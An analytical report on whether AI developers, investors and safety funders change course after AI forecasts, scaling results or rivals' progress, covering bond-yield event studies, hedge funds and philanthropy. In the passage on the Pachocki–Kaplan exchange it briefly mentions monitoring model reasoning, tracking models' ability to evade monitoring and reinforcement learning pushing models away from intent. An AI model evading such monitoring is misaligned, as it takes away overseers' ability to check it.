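| September 8 | OpenAI publishes |

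The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the computing cost at several million dollars. The rumour was wrong in its details. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, were collaborating privately and had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, not a Millennium Prize Problem.

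OpenAI gives two motives for the effort, the rumours and the "step change" in its new model's performance. The rumours best explain the timing, since the model had been in training for only four days and the company started work on the day it heard them. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* quotes Altman's explanation, "We were curious if ours could do it too." The model's strength explains why the attempt seemed worthwhile. A company with a model that did unusually well on mathematics benchmarks would probably have tried it on famous problems within weeks or months, even without the rumours.

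The rumour started the search, but OpenAI's largest shift of resources followed one of its own results, so neither motive explains why Navier–Stokes got so many agents. OpenAI first spread the agents over several problems, including some easier ones. Nearly 100 agents then surprised the company by solving a version of Navier–Stokes without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes only after seeing this result. Navier–Stokes eventually accounted for about 130 billion of the 300 billion tokens the agents produced.

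Each side put pressure on the other. According to Quanta Magazine, Buckmaster and Alpöge had planned to keep working on a more elegant write-up but hurried after word of their progress reached OpenAI. They announced their results 12 hours before OpenAI did, and Buckmaster apologised for the quality of one of the papers.

How much OpenAI learned is also uncertain. Buckmaster and Alpöge had used OpenAI's tools in their work, and OpenAI was asked whether it had trained its model on their sessions. It said that its researchers and agents did not see the pair's work before publication. It thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. If it had, OpenAI was drawing on more than a rumour, whether or not anyone there knew.

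Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, compared this to computer security, where a rumour of a bug can now be enough for someone to set agents looking for it. He suggested that knowing an unpublished solution exists might likewise lead people to spend millions of dollars. Knowing that a problem can be solved makes it less risky to spend money on solving it, much as a scaling law makes a large training run less risky. But several million dollars is very little beside the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in that quarter. The episode is strong evidence that a rumour can redirect an existing model for a few days, but it does little to show that one would change a data-centre order or the plan for the next model.

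### OpenAI publishes its loss record

In November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's loss record, which gave rivals much more to respond to. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main scaling results. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki also forecast further transformative abilities between about 0.68 and 0.70, and thought an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

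Pachocki proposed that developers use the measure to restrain themselves, by agreeing not to go beyond a certain loss until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be. The day after he published, there was no report that another laboratory had agreed to adopt the measure, according to *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

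The same figures could encourage a competitor that had shifted effort from pretraining to other methods after 2024 to shift some of it back. Raschka welcomed the figures as rare evidence from a closed laboratory that pretraining was not plateauing.

It also had reasons to hesitate. METR's researchers found that the estimated acceleration, which Cotra, Denain and Cunningham had put at about sevenfold, ranged from four to ten times depending on how they fitted the trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) adds that two indices of overall AI capability, one by METR and one by Epoch AI, show no matching break. METR tentatively suggests that models also differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem, so benchmark scores can rise while loss barely moves. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape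 of OpenAI's curve was an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz thought possible but unlikely.

Anthropic replied after 12 days. Jared Kaplan, who had led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), writing that he was "responding in kind". Anthropic had started the exchange in September, when its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave figures on how much of its AI research was done by AI, how well it oversaw its agents and how it divided its computing power.

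Kaplan doubted that loss would work as a limit on its own. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on Anthropic's index, so a limit based on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), describes two further objections. A developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. Limits on pretraining might push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thought could make models more likely to depart from what people intend. He wanted to track loss alongside overall ability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI was speeding up AI research.

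In his reply, he revealed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Faisal writes that this is far less than outsiders had assumed. A competitor that thought it had too few chips might conclude that it could catch up through better algorithms.

The exchange has so far produced disclosures and proposals, but no developer has publicly attributed a change in budget or training plans to OpenAI's figures. Faisal reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks in late November, but gives self-improving AI as the reason. Mowshowitz called on Google and other developers to publish their figures too, but Anthropic's is the only documented reply. Two weeks is too short for an outsider to see a change in a training programme that takes months.

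### Forecasts, results or rivals?

Developers' fastest recorded reactions were to rivals. OpenAI acted on the Navier–Stokes rumour the same day, and Google reorganised teams within weeks of ChatGPT's release, though copying GPT-3 took between six months and two years. Much of this difference comes from what each response requires. Setting an existing model to work takes hours, while training a new one requires chips, data and engineers. So a short delay doesn't prove that a rumour mattered more to a company than a scaling law did.

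The reasons developers wrote down at the time are better evidence of why plans changed than delays are, and they point more to demonstrated results. The teams behind GPT-3, BLOOM and PaLM 2 each cited a scaling result as a reason for a specific choice about model size or data. All three teams had already decided to build a large model, so the results changed what they built but weren't why they built it. Rivals seem to be the motive more often, as Google was for OpenAI in 2015 and OpenAI was for Google in 2022.

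The effects of scaling results and rivals' progress are often impossible to separate, because a rival's progress usually also shows that something works. The Navier–Stokes rumour comes closest to showing the effect of a rival's progress alone, since it conveyed no method or verified result but was enough to start a project costing millions of dollars. However, OpenAI already had a model capable of the work, and EleutherAI's experience with GPT-3 shows how little a developer can do without the means to respond.

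There is no comparable record of a developer changing a budget or a project because of a public forecast that AI will reach some level by some year. Legg's early date for human-level AI was his own, and OpenAI's founders declined to give a date. The lack of a record may partly reflect what companies choose to reveal. They gain from telling investors and customers that they are ahead of rivals, and have little reason to say that an outsider's forecast changed their minds. They may also learn little from public forecasts, since they have their own private results.

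If other developers moved computing power back to pretraining in the coming months, that would not show that they were acting on Pachocki's suggestion that pretraining could advance very quickly in 2027. They could equally be acting on the losses he published beside it, which show that a rival has already made the method work.

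## Do investors move money when AI forecasts change?

AI developers rarely explain their plans, but share and bond prices reflect investors' reactions to AI news within minutes. These prices are therefore the most detailed record of how anyone responds to news of AI progress. They are easy to misread, because a company's market value can fall by billions of dollars without anyone taking money out of the company.

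### How an event study works

An event study compares what a price did around an announcement with what it would probably have done otherwise. For a share, researchers usually start from its past relationship with the whole market. If R is the share's return on the day and M is the market's, the part that the market doesn't explain, called the abnormal return, is

R − (a + bM)

where a and b come from fitting the two series over an earlier period. Suppose a is zero and b is 1.5, so the share usually moves 1.5% when the market moves 1%. If the market falls 1% on the day of the news and the share falls 4%, the abnormal return is −2.5%. The researcher adds up these returns over a few days and checks whether the total is unusually large for that share.

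The method works poorly if the news leaked early, because the price will already have moved. If the central bank made an announcement the same afternoon, researchers can't tell from that event alone which news moved the price. Studying many announcements together helps, because the effects of unrelated news should roughly average out.

Even a clean share-price result shows that investors changed their beliefs, not that funding for AI development changed. When one investor sells a share, another buys it, and the company receives no money. The price matters to the company later if it wants to issue new shares or borrow. Money reaches AI development when a developer sells new shares or borrows, or when a company spends its profits on data centres.

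### What AI should do to interest rates

Some of the most careful work on AI and markets concerns government bonds, which have no direct connection to AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argued that investors who expected transformative AI soon would push up real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. A simple version of the standard theory gives

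r ≈ ρ + p + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, p is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that leaves nobody to spend their savings, and g is the expected growth of consumption. The number γ measures how quickly extra spending loses value as people get richer. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or doubt they will be alive, so borrowers have to offer higher interest rates to attract savings.

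With ρ at 1%, γ at 2 and growth at 1%, the rate is 3%. If expected growth rises to 5%, the rate rises to 11%. If growth stays at 1% but people see a 2% yearly chance of catastrophe, the rate rises to 5%. The simple version leaves out the effect of greater uncertainty about future income, which lowers the rate because people save more as a precaution.

When Chow and colleagues wrote, 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They thought this meant either that transformative AI was unlikely in that period or that markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. In either case, investors had not acted on forecasts of powerful AI within a decade or two.

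### Bond yields around model releases

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tested how US government bond yields move when AI companies release major models. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer earns at today's price, so it falls when the price rises. The paper's July 2026 revision covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025 for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. On average, yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks.

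To check whether chance could explain this, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and repeated the analysis on each set. They also split the releases using Metaculus, a website that pools people's predictions. Around 17 releases, its median date for the first general AI system moved closer, and around the other 13 it moved further away. The table gives p-values, the chance of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect on yields, after a correction for testing many kinds of bond:

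| Releases | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| 17 where the forecast date moved closer | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 13 where the forecast date moved away | 0.976 | 0.744 |

The middle row comes closer than any other result to showing that investors respond when AI forecasts change. But a strong new model would move both the forecast and the bond market, so the result doesn't show that investors read Metaculus.

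The result is fairly robust but not secure. It remains statistically significant when any one date is removed, but not when certain pairs or trios are. One of the dates is March 14, 2023, when GPT-4 and the first Claude came out, four days after Silicon Valley Bank's collapse led investors to rush into government bonds. A second test, which allows for one laboratory's release hastening another's, gave weaker results for the full set of releases. Yields also tended to start falling 10 to 15 trading days before a release, either because the news had leaked through outside testers or because something else was pushing yields down.

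Shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, showed no clear pattern around the releases, and neither did the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Trading volume in government bonds didn't change systematically either, so even where prices moved, there is no sign of an unusual amount of trading.

### Why did yields fall?

Chow and colleagues' argument predicts that good news about AI will raise yields, but Andrews and Farboodi found the opposite. Taken literally, their version of the theory requires each release to have lowered either expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome here means either a catastrophe or an economy so rich that money stops mattering. With γ at 2, the two changes have the same effect on r. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to 2.93 points, so investors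 would have had to put the yearly chance at 2.93% or higher to begin with. Andrews and Farboodi find the magnitudes large and the model's assumptions implausible.

Other economists have offered explanations in which investors became more optimistic about AI. Caleb Maresca of New York University, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), built a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. In it, AI makes shareholders richer, while people who rely on wages and safe bonds become worse off and want to save more. Ricardo Caballero has suggested that AI makes rich households richer and that they save much of the gain.

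Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, proposed instead that faster growth would improve the US government's finances and make its debt safer. If so, the price of insurance against a US default should fall around releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern like this.

None of these accounts explains why yields fell on good news but did not rise on bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news was still good, only less so. On a separate Metaculus question, the probability that human-level AI would arrive before 2040 rose slightly on average even around the 13 disappointing releases.

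The closest things to replications come from the same data. The first version of the study used 15 release dates from five laboratories, according to MIT Sloan, and doubling the sample did not change the direction of the result. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) built on that first version and separated models that anyone can download from those that companies keep private. Yields fell around the closed releases but rose around the open ones. If that holds up, investors care about who will control a new model as well as how capable it is, so a forecast that gives only a date would omit something they respond to.

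### The Citrini scenario

On Sunday, February 22, 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, and Alap Shah published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", a forecast written as a memo from June 2028. Unlike a model release, it gave investors almost no new evidence. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarizes the scenario, in which AI agents have by then replaced many software engineers, financial advisers and middle managers. Companies lay off staff and spend the savings on more AI, which leads to more layoffs. Unemployment reaches 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38%. Well-paid people who lost their jobs default on their mortgages, and software companies default on their debts because customers use AI to build their own programs.

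The next day the S&P 500 fell by about 1%. Shares in companies the essay had described as victims of AI, including American Express and the delivery company DoorDash, fell much further. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) called the drop perhaps the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

Other news makes it hard to isolate the essay's effect on share prices that Monday. The Supreme Court had struck down many of President Trump's tariffs on the Friday, and over the weekend he announced a new 15% tariff on imports from around the world. IBM's shares fell about 13% on the Monday after Anthropic promoted its coding tool as a way to modernise COBOL, an old programming language that brings IBM a lot of business. Investors were already nervous. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *People are getting fake news on their phones* that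 software companies had lost about $2 trillion in value over the preceding weeks, after Anthropic showed what its Claude models could now do. The tariffs explain a fall in the whole market better than they explain why the companies Citrini named fell most, so the essay probably had some effect.

Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a reply that week by its strategist Frank Flight. He pointed out that job postings for software engineers were up 11% from a year earlier, and that daily use of AI at work was stable. He argued that new technologies usually spread slowly at first, then faster, then level off. Replacing office workers on the scale Citrini described would, he said, take vastly more computing power, and the demand would raise its price until some people were cheaper to employ than AI. He also argued that profits from AI would be spent, invested or taxed, so total spending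 in the economy would not collapse.

Flight's point about computing power suggests why the scenario gave investors little reason to sell chipmakers. In Citrini's story, companies keep buying more AI throughout the downturn. That would hurt businesses that AI might replace but, if anything, help those that supply it.

Lichtenberg describes investors turning from technology shares to companies with "heavy assets, low obsolescence", meaning those with factories or pipelines that software can't replace. This changed the relative prices of shares, but the S&P 500 fell less than 2% over the month. The shift doesn't show that money moved into AI. Anthropic raised $30 billion from investors that February, but it announced the deal ten days before the essay came out. Software companies may since have found it harder to borrow, which would affect actual investment, but in the industry that AI threatens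 rather than in AI itself.

### The DeepSeek shock

A year earlier, news of cheaper AI had directly lowered chipmakers' share prices. In late December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a language model and estimated that its final training run had cost about $5.6 million, far less than people assumed American laboratories were paying. On January 20, 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on the earlier one, which performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1. The following Monday, January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, and the company lost almost $600 billion in value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then.

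On its face this was news of faster progress, since a given amount of computing power could produce more capability than investors had thought. They sold shares in chipmakers, fearing that AI developers would need fewer chips. Others argued that people would find more uses for cheaper AI, which would raise demand for chips. Both arguments start from the same finding, so an investor can't tell from a forecast of faster progress whether to buy or sell Nvidia.

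Investors reacted only after the cost estimate had been public for a month and R1 for a week. A researcher who looked for a reaction on either publication date would have missed the largest one on record.

Chip buyers did not visibly cut investment after the scaling result caused an enormous fall in the share price. Three days before the fall, Meta had announced plans to spend $60 billion to $65 billion in 2025, and it ended up spending about $72 billion. Within two weeks of the fall, Alphabet, which owns Google, announced plans to spend about $75 billion that year and Amazon about $100 billion, both well above their 2024 spending.

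### METR's chart and Nvidia's shares

Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in the development of the most advanced models. In April 2025, she argued in *Enough about AI timelines* (Elmore, 2025) that people worried about AI spend too much time discussing timelines. One reader added that an investor who became convinced that timelines are short, but not that AI is dangerous, would rush to put money into AI.

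Ben West replied that he had shared this worry before publishing a paper that Elmore might have had in mind. He noticed no bounce in Nvidia's share price afterwards and said a meaningful effect would have surprised him, though it was hard to say. West didn't name the paper, but it was most likely *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which had introduced METR's time horizons the month before. It found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If the trend carried over to real software work, AI would be able to automate many tasks that take a person a month within five years.

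His observation can't rule out much. METR published on March 19, 2025, the day of a Federal Reserve decision on interest rates and during Nvidia's annual conference. Nvidia was worth nearly $3 trillion, and its shares often moved 2% or 3% in a day, so a 1% effect, worth close to $30 billion, would not have stood out. A single day's price also wouldn't show the slower influence on investors that Nguyen and Fithian attributed to the chart.

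West also said that most venture capital firms that took short timelines seriously were too small to buy into the leading AI laboratories, so they looked for start-ups that build products on top of existing models. He thought this might still speed up AI somewhat, but less directly than funding the laboratories. He acknowledged that the investors who contacted him were not a random sample.

### From "Situational Awareness" to a hedge fund

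Leopold Aschenbrenner's case shows the clearest link between a forecast and an investment, because he made both. He had worked at OpenAI on how to control AI systems more capable than people. In June 2024 he published "Situational Awareness", a book-length essay that extended trends in computing power and algorithms to argue that AI able to do an AI researcher's work was strikingly plausible by 2027. He also warned that the laboratories were guarding their secrets poorly, and predicted a vast build-up of chips and power stations.

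He then invested on that basis, as Goldman (2025) recounts in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*. His fund, also called Situational Awareness, started in 2024 with about $225 million and had more than $1.5 billion by October 2025. The Next Web's *The man who wrote the AI-boom bible just got margin-called* lists among its backers the founders of the payments company Stripe and the trading firm Jane Street. Fortune (2026) reported in March 2026 that the fund's largest holding was Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells, and that the fund had mainly bet on electricity and computing capacity instead of AI developers.

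In the first half of 2026 the fund gained 439%, partly with borrowed money. Then chip and memory shares fell, while the software shares it had bet against rose. NDTV's *He Was Called The "Nostradamus" Of AI, Then His Fund Lost Billions* puts the loss in July at about 67%, which left the fund up around 80% on the year. To repay its lenders, the fund had to sell its listed shares to Citadel, a hedge fund group with the same founder as Citadel Securities.

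Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* reports that the fund's assets peaked at $45 billion and were about $10 billion after the sale, though another account says only that it managed more than $20 billion before the crisis. The latest figure, from Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* on November 19, 2026, is more than $10 billion, mostly in private companies. About half of that is a stake in Anthropic.

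Very little of the $45 billion reached an AI developer. When the fund bought Bloom Energy shares on the stock exchange, the money went to the shares' previous owners. If the fund bought its Anthropic stake from the company in a funding round, Anthropic could spend that money on computing power. But Anthropic would have received less than the stake's estimated current value of $5 billion, because the company's value has risen steeply since then.

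It is also unclear how much of this the essay caused. Aschenbrenner announced the fund and its first backers at about the same time as he published the essay, so those backers had already decided to invest. Later investors may have joined because the essay persuaded them or because the fund was making very high returns. Still, the case shows that someone who once worked on safety could respond to one forecast by both calling for precautions and directing billions of dollars towards the companies supplying the AI industry.

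Aschenbrenner's fund lost 65% after fees in the third quarter, according to *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* (Dina, 2026). He is as confident about AI as ever, but he has changed his mind about which companies will profit. In his letter, he backs Anthropic and expects Nvidia to lose its protection from competitors.

Recent share prices have given him little support. At the end of September the fund held more than $440 million of shares in SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out computing power for AI. The shares fell 58% in October, according to Hedgeweek, as investors worried about high valuations and how companies would pay for new data centres. Investors sold even though evidence of rapid AI progress was stronger than ever, after AI solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems in September.

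### What the largest companies spend, and why

A few companies supply most of the money for AI from their own funds. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and Fortune reported in October 2026 that they planned to spend up to about $740 billion in 2026. That would be an increase of up to 80%, slightly faster than the 70% a year that Epoch AI measured for the largest cloud companies after GPT-4. Spending has grown so steadily that no single forecast stands out as a turning point.

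Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, inferred companies' expectations from their spending. They put 2025 spending by the five largest American technology companies at $380 billion and argued that these companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. The spending therefore implies that the companies expect a large rise in productivity, although with great uncertainty. This inference can't show whether their optimism came from published forecasts, their own laboratories or their sales figures.

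Executives mostly cite customer demand to explain their spending. Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet rent out computing power, and all three have told investors that they could sell more if they had more. In January 2026 Microsoft reported that customers had committed to about $625 billion of future purchases. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave a second reason in July 2024, saying that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. A company that believes its rivals will keep building can reason this way without predicting when powerful AI will arrive.

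Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has come closest to basing a budget on timelines. In October 2025, when Meta had no comparable cloud business, he told investors that some people expected superintelligence within a few years and others in five to seven years or longer. He wanted to build capacity early so that Meta would be ready for the most optimistic cases. If superintelligence took longer, Meta could use the computers for its existing business and build more slowly for a while. Meta's shares fell 11% the next day, although its results also included a one-off tax charge of nearly $16 billion. His statement shows how a company can use a wide range of dates to justify spending as if the earliest one were right, but it doesn't show that a forecast changed Meta's plan.

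In November 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, said that his estimate for human-level AI had moved later, to around 2030. The four companies had raised their spending plans weeks earlier, and they raised them again in the new year. If forecast dates drove these budgets, the later date should have restrained them, so customer demand and rivalry are more likely to be the main reason for the spending.

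However, the distinction between customer demand and forecasts is less clear than executives suggest. About 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion in future sales was to OpenAI, which was losing money and relied on investors who were betting that AI would become far more capable. Microsoft counts the contract as customer demand, but OpenAI can pay for it only if enough people keep believing that forecast.

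## Have safety researchers and their funders changed course when timelines shortened?

Unlike Microsoft and Amazon, charities that fund AI safety can't point to customers to explain their spending, so their beliefs about when powerful AI will arrive should matter more to their budgets. The largest of these funders is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has both commissioned AI forecasts and funded safety research, which makes it a good place to look for a link between the two.

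### The biological anchors forecast

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* put Open Philanthropy's wealth at $20 billion, probably most of the money in the field. In 2020 the foundation asked Ajeya Cotra, then one of its senior researchers, to estimate when AI would reach human level. She estimated when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

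She began by estimating the computation needed to train such a system, using reference points, or "anchors", from biology. The lowest was the computation a human brain performs while growing up, about 10^24 operations. The highest was all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed during evolution, about 10^41 operations. Between them were several estimates for training an artificial neural network roughly as powerful as a brain. She gave each anchor a weight and, as Epoch AI explains, reserved 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

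Transformative AI then becomes affordable in the first year, t, when

S(t) × P(t) ≥ R(t)

Here S is the most anyone will spend on a single training run, P is the number of operations a dollar buys, and R is the number of operations required, which falls as algorithms improve. Because R is uncertain, the method gives a probability for each year instead of a single date. Cotra's median was about 2050.

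*Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) asked readers not to share the draft "in a low-bandwidth way", for example by posting its main charts on social media, because it might contain errors and did not yet represent Open Philanthropy's official view. These reasons had nothing to do with attracting investors. Anyone could still open the draft. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) credits discussions with two technical advisers, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, as its starting point. Amodei now runs Anthropic, so at least one future head of a leading AI company knew this line of reasoning before the public did.

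Cotra's forecast does not seem to have changed Open Philanthropy's grants much. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then led the foundation, had already put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and cited this as a reason to prioritize AI risk. Cotra's median of 2050 was compatible with that estimate. A median of 2150 might have led the foundation to cut back, so the report may have mattered by confirming the existing plan, but a list of grants would not show that effect.

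A better test came in August 2022, when Cotra moved her own median forecast from 2050 to 2040. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, she wrote that in theory Open Philanthropy should therefore give more to AI risk relative to other causes, but this made little difference in practice because the foundation already wanted to spend more on AI and lacked the staff to find and assess grants. She expected the main effect on her own behaviour to be expressing more urgency when recruiting people.

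Another funder did offer to let forecasts change how it spent its money. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that changed its estimates of when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. FTX went bankrupt that November, before anyone could see whether new estimates would affect the fund's grants.

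### 80,000 Hours and MIRI

80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, is the clearest case of an organisation changing its plans and citing a forecast as the reason. In March 2025, it announced that it would focus on helping people work on the safe development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) (80,000 Hours, 2025). It thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, which was much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It also thought there was limited time to influence the technology before laws and norms took shape.

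80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, so the change was in how its staff spent their time. The charity planned to publish almost nothing new on subjects unrelated to AGI and to do little or no research into careers in other fields. It would also do less to build effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to help others. One reader of the announcement objected to these cuts. She wanted 80,000 Hours to start a separate AI organisation and keep its broad service. She argued that if transformative AI was only five years away, the world also needed experts on nuclear war and pandemics to be doing their best work now.

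80,000 Hours based its own forecast on the resources going into AI and the speed of recent progress, so the progress itself may have caused the change in plans. The charity also thanked people who had pressed it to check whether its plans fitted its beliefs about timelines, which suggests that its beliefs had changed some time before its plans did.

In January 2026, 80,000 Hours changed its forecast again. According to a note in its *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it replaced "AGI by 2030" with "AGI within the next decade" because it now thought AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. It kept the same strategy, much as the American missile programme outlasted the estimate that had helped to justify it. However, a delay of a few years weakens the case for working on AI much less than the absence of the expected Soviet missiles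 weakened the case for building more American ones.

Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), responded by doing less research. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical work, which it considered extremely unlikely to succeed in time. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists MIRI's technical research as closed in 2024 and counts five full-time staff in its advocacy work, which started the same year. MIRI explained the change by comparing the speed of AI progress with that of safety research, without giving a particular date. A count of safety researchers can miss this kind of response, because people who conclude that time is too short for research may leave the field of research.

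### How fast is safety funding growing?

Funding has increased substantially since then. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field. Coefficient Giving expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, more than in all of 2025.

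Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on November 1, lists 13 funders. Their AI safety giving adds up to about $566 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. The table sets these totals beside capital spending by the four largest cloud and internet companies:

| | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Increase | Money added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charitable funding for AI safety | $566 million | $1.85 billion | 227% | $1.29 billion |
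| Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | $410 billion | Up to $740 billion | Up to 80% | Up to $330 billion |

In percentage terms, safety funding is growing nearly three times as fast. In dollars, the four companies are adding about 250 times as much.

The safety figures are rough. Some money appears twice because one funder gives it to another. The 2026 total includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which by November had not published a list of its AI grants. Without that $250 million, the increase is 183%. Two of the funders have no figure for 2025, which makes the growth look faster than it was. Many of the new grants cover two or three years, so a commitment made in 2026 may pay for work in 2028. Neither total includes government funding or what AI companies spend on their own safety work.

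The number of people working on AI safety has grown much more slowly. The fitted curves in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* give yearly growth of 21% for technical staff and about 30% for others, while its totals for 2022 and 2025 imply 40% overall. The totals give a higher rate partly because the newer count includes organisations that the 2022 count missed, which exaggerates growth. The curves understate growth because they assume that every organisation has always had its present staff. For example, they count 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, when it was a tiny start-up.

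The analysis probably misses people too. One reader noticed that its estimates for past years keep rising as the author finds more organisations, and suggested the true number could be 50% to 100% higher. Others thought its counts for the AI companies were too low, though even a generous count would be small. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, wrote that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Another reader of the analysis estimated that capabilities research was growing by 30% to 40% a year, so by headcount safety has at best kept pace.

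At the three main machine learning conferences, the share of accepted papers about AI safety rose from 1.5% in 2023 to 8.3% in 2026, according to an automated classification. Only about a sixth of the 2026 safety papers that could be checked had a known link to a safety organisation or funder. Most of the growth came from researchers with no obvious funding from a safety charity, and some of them may simply have taken up the subject as chatbots became popular.

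### Did forecasts cause the growth?

Coefficient Giving has explained its decisions in unusual detail, and its explanations changed during 2026. In March its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that funding for technical safety research had risen from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. He attributed the increase mainly to better AI models, which had made safety experiments more practical. The field now lacked money and people more than useful research ideas. A funder could reach that conclusion without any view about when transformative AI will arrive.

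In the same letter, Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because helping to create new organisations takes up so much staff time. Six months later, the foundation expected to commit over $1 billion. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grants gave shorter timelines as a reason for the change, writing that many experts now expected transformative AI sooner. The head had also shortened their own timeline, citing rapid progress in capabilities, AI agents that write software, AI companies' revenue growth and personal daily use of AI. The shorter timeline came largely from watching AI improve, and investors could see the same revenue figures.

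The foundation's second reason was that it expected a wave of new donations and wanted to build up organisations that could use them well. Berger had written in March that the AI boom seemed likely to produce a surge of new philanthropy. If so, money from the boom is funding part of the safety response, regardless of anyone's forecasts.

Berger's account of his own views suggests that forecasts can also persuade people when they come true, which may be years after publication. He had begun each of the past few years half expecting progress to slow down, and was struck by how much more accurate people with short timelines had been. His letter includes METR's chart of time horizons. A study of changes in grants soon after a forecast appeared would miss this delayed influence. Berger also noted that expecting a recent trend to continue is the kind of thinking that can drive a bubble.

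Spending on causes with no direct connection to AI offers a rough comparison. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that GiveWell, which recommends charities that mostly work on global health, made $418 million of grants in 2025 and expected to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026, an increase of about 140%. Coefficient Giving, which made the $1 billion commitment, expected its AI safety commitments to rise by about 185%. Both figures reflect decisions by the same wealthy donors to give faster, so the difference between them is a better guide than the 185% to how much of the increase is specific to AI. The comparison is still imperfect, because expected donations from the AI boom are also a reason to expand global health programmes.

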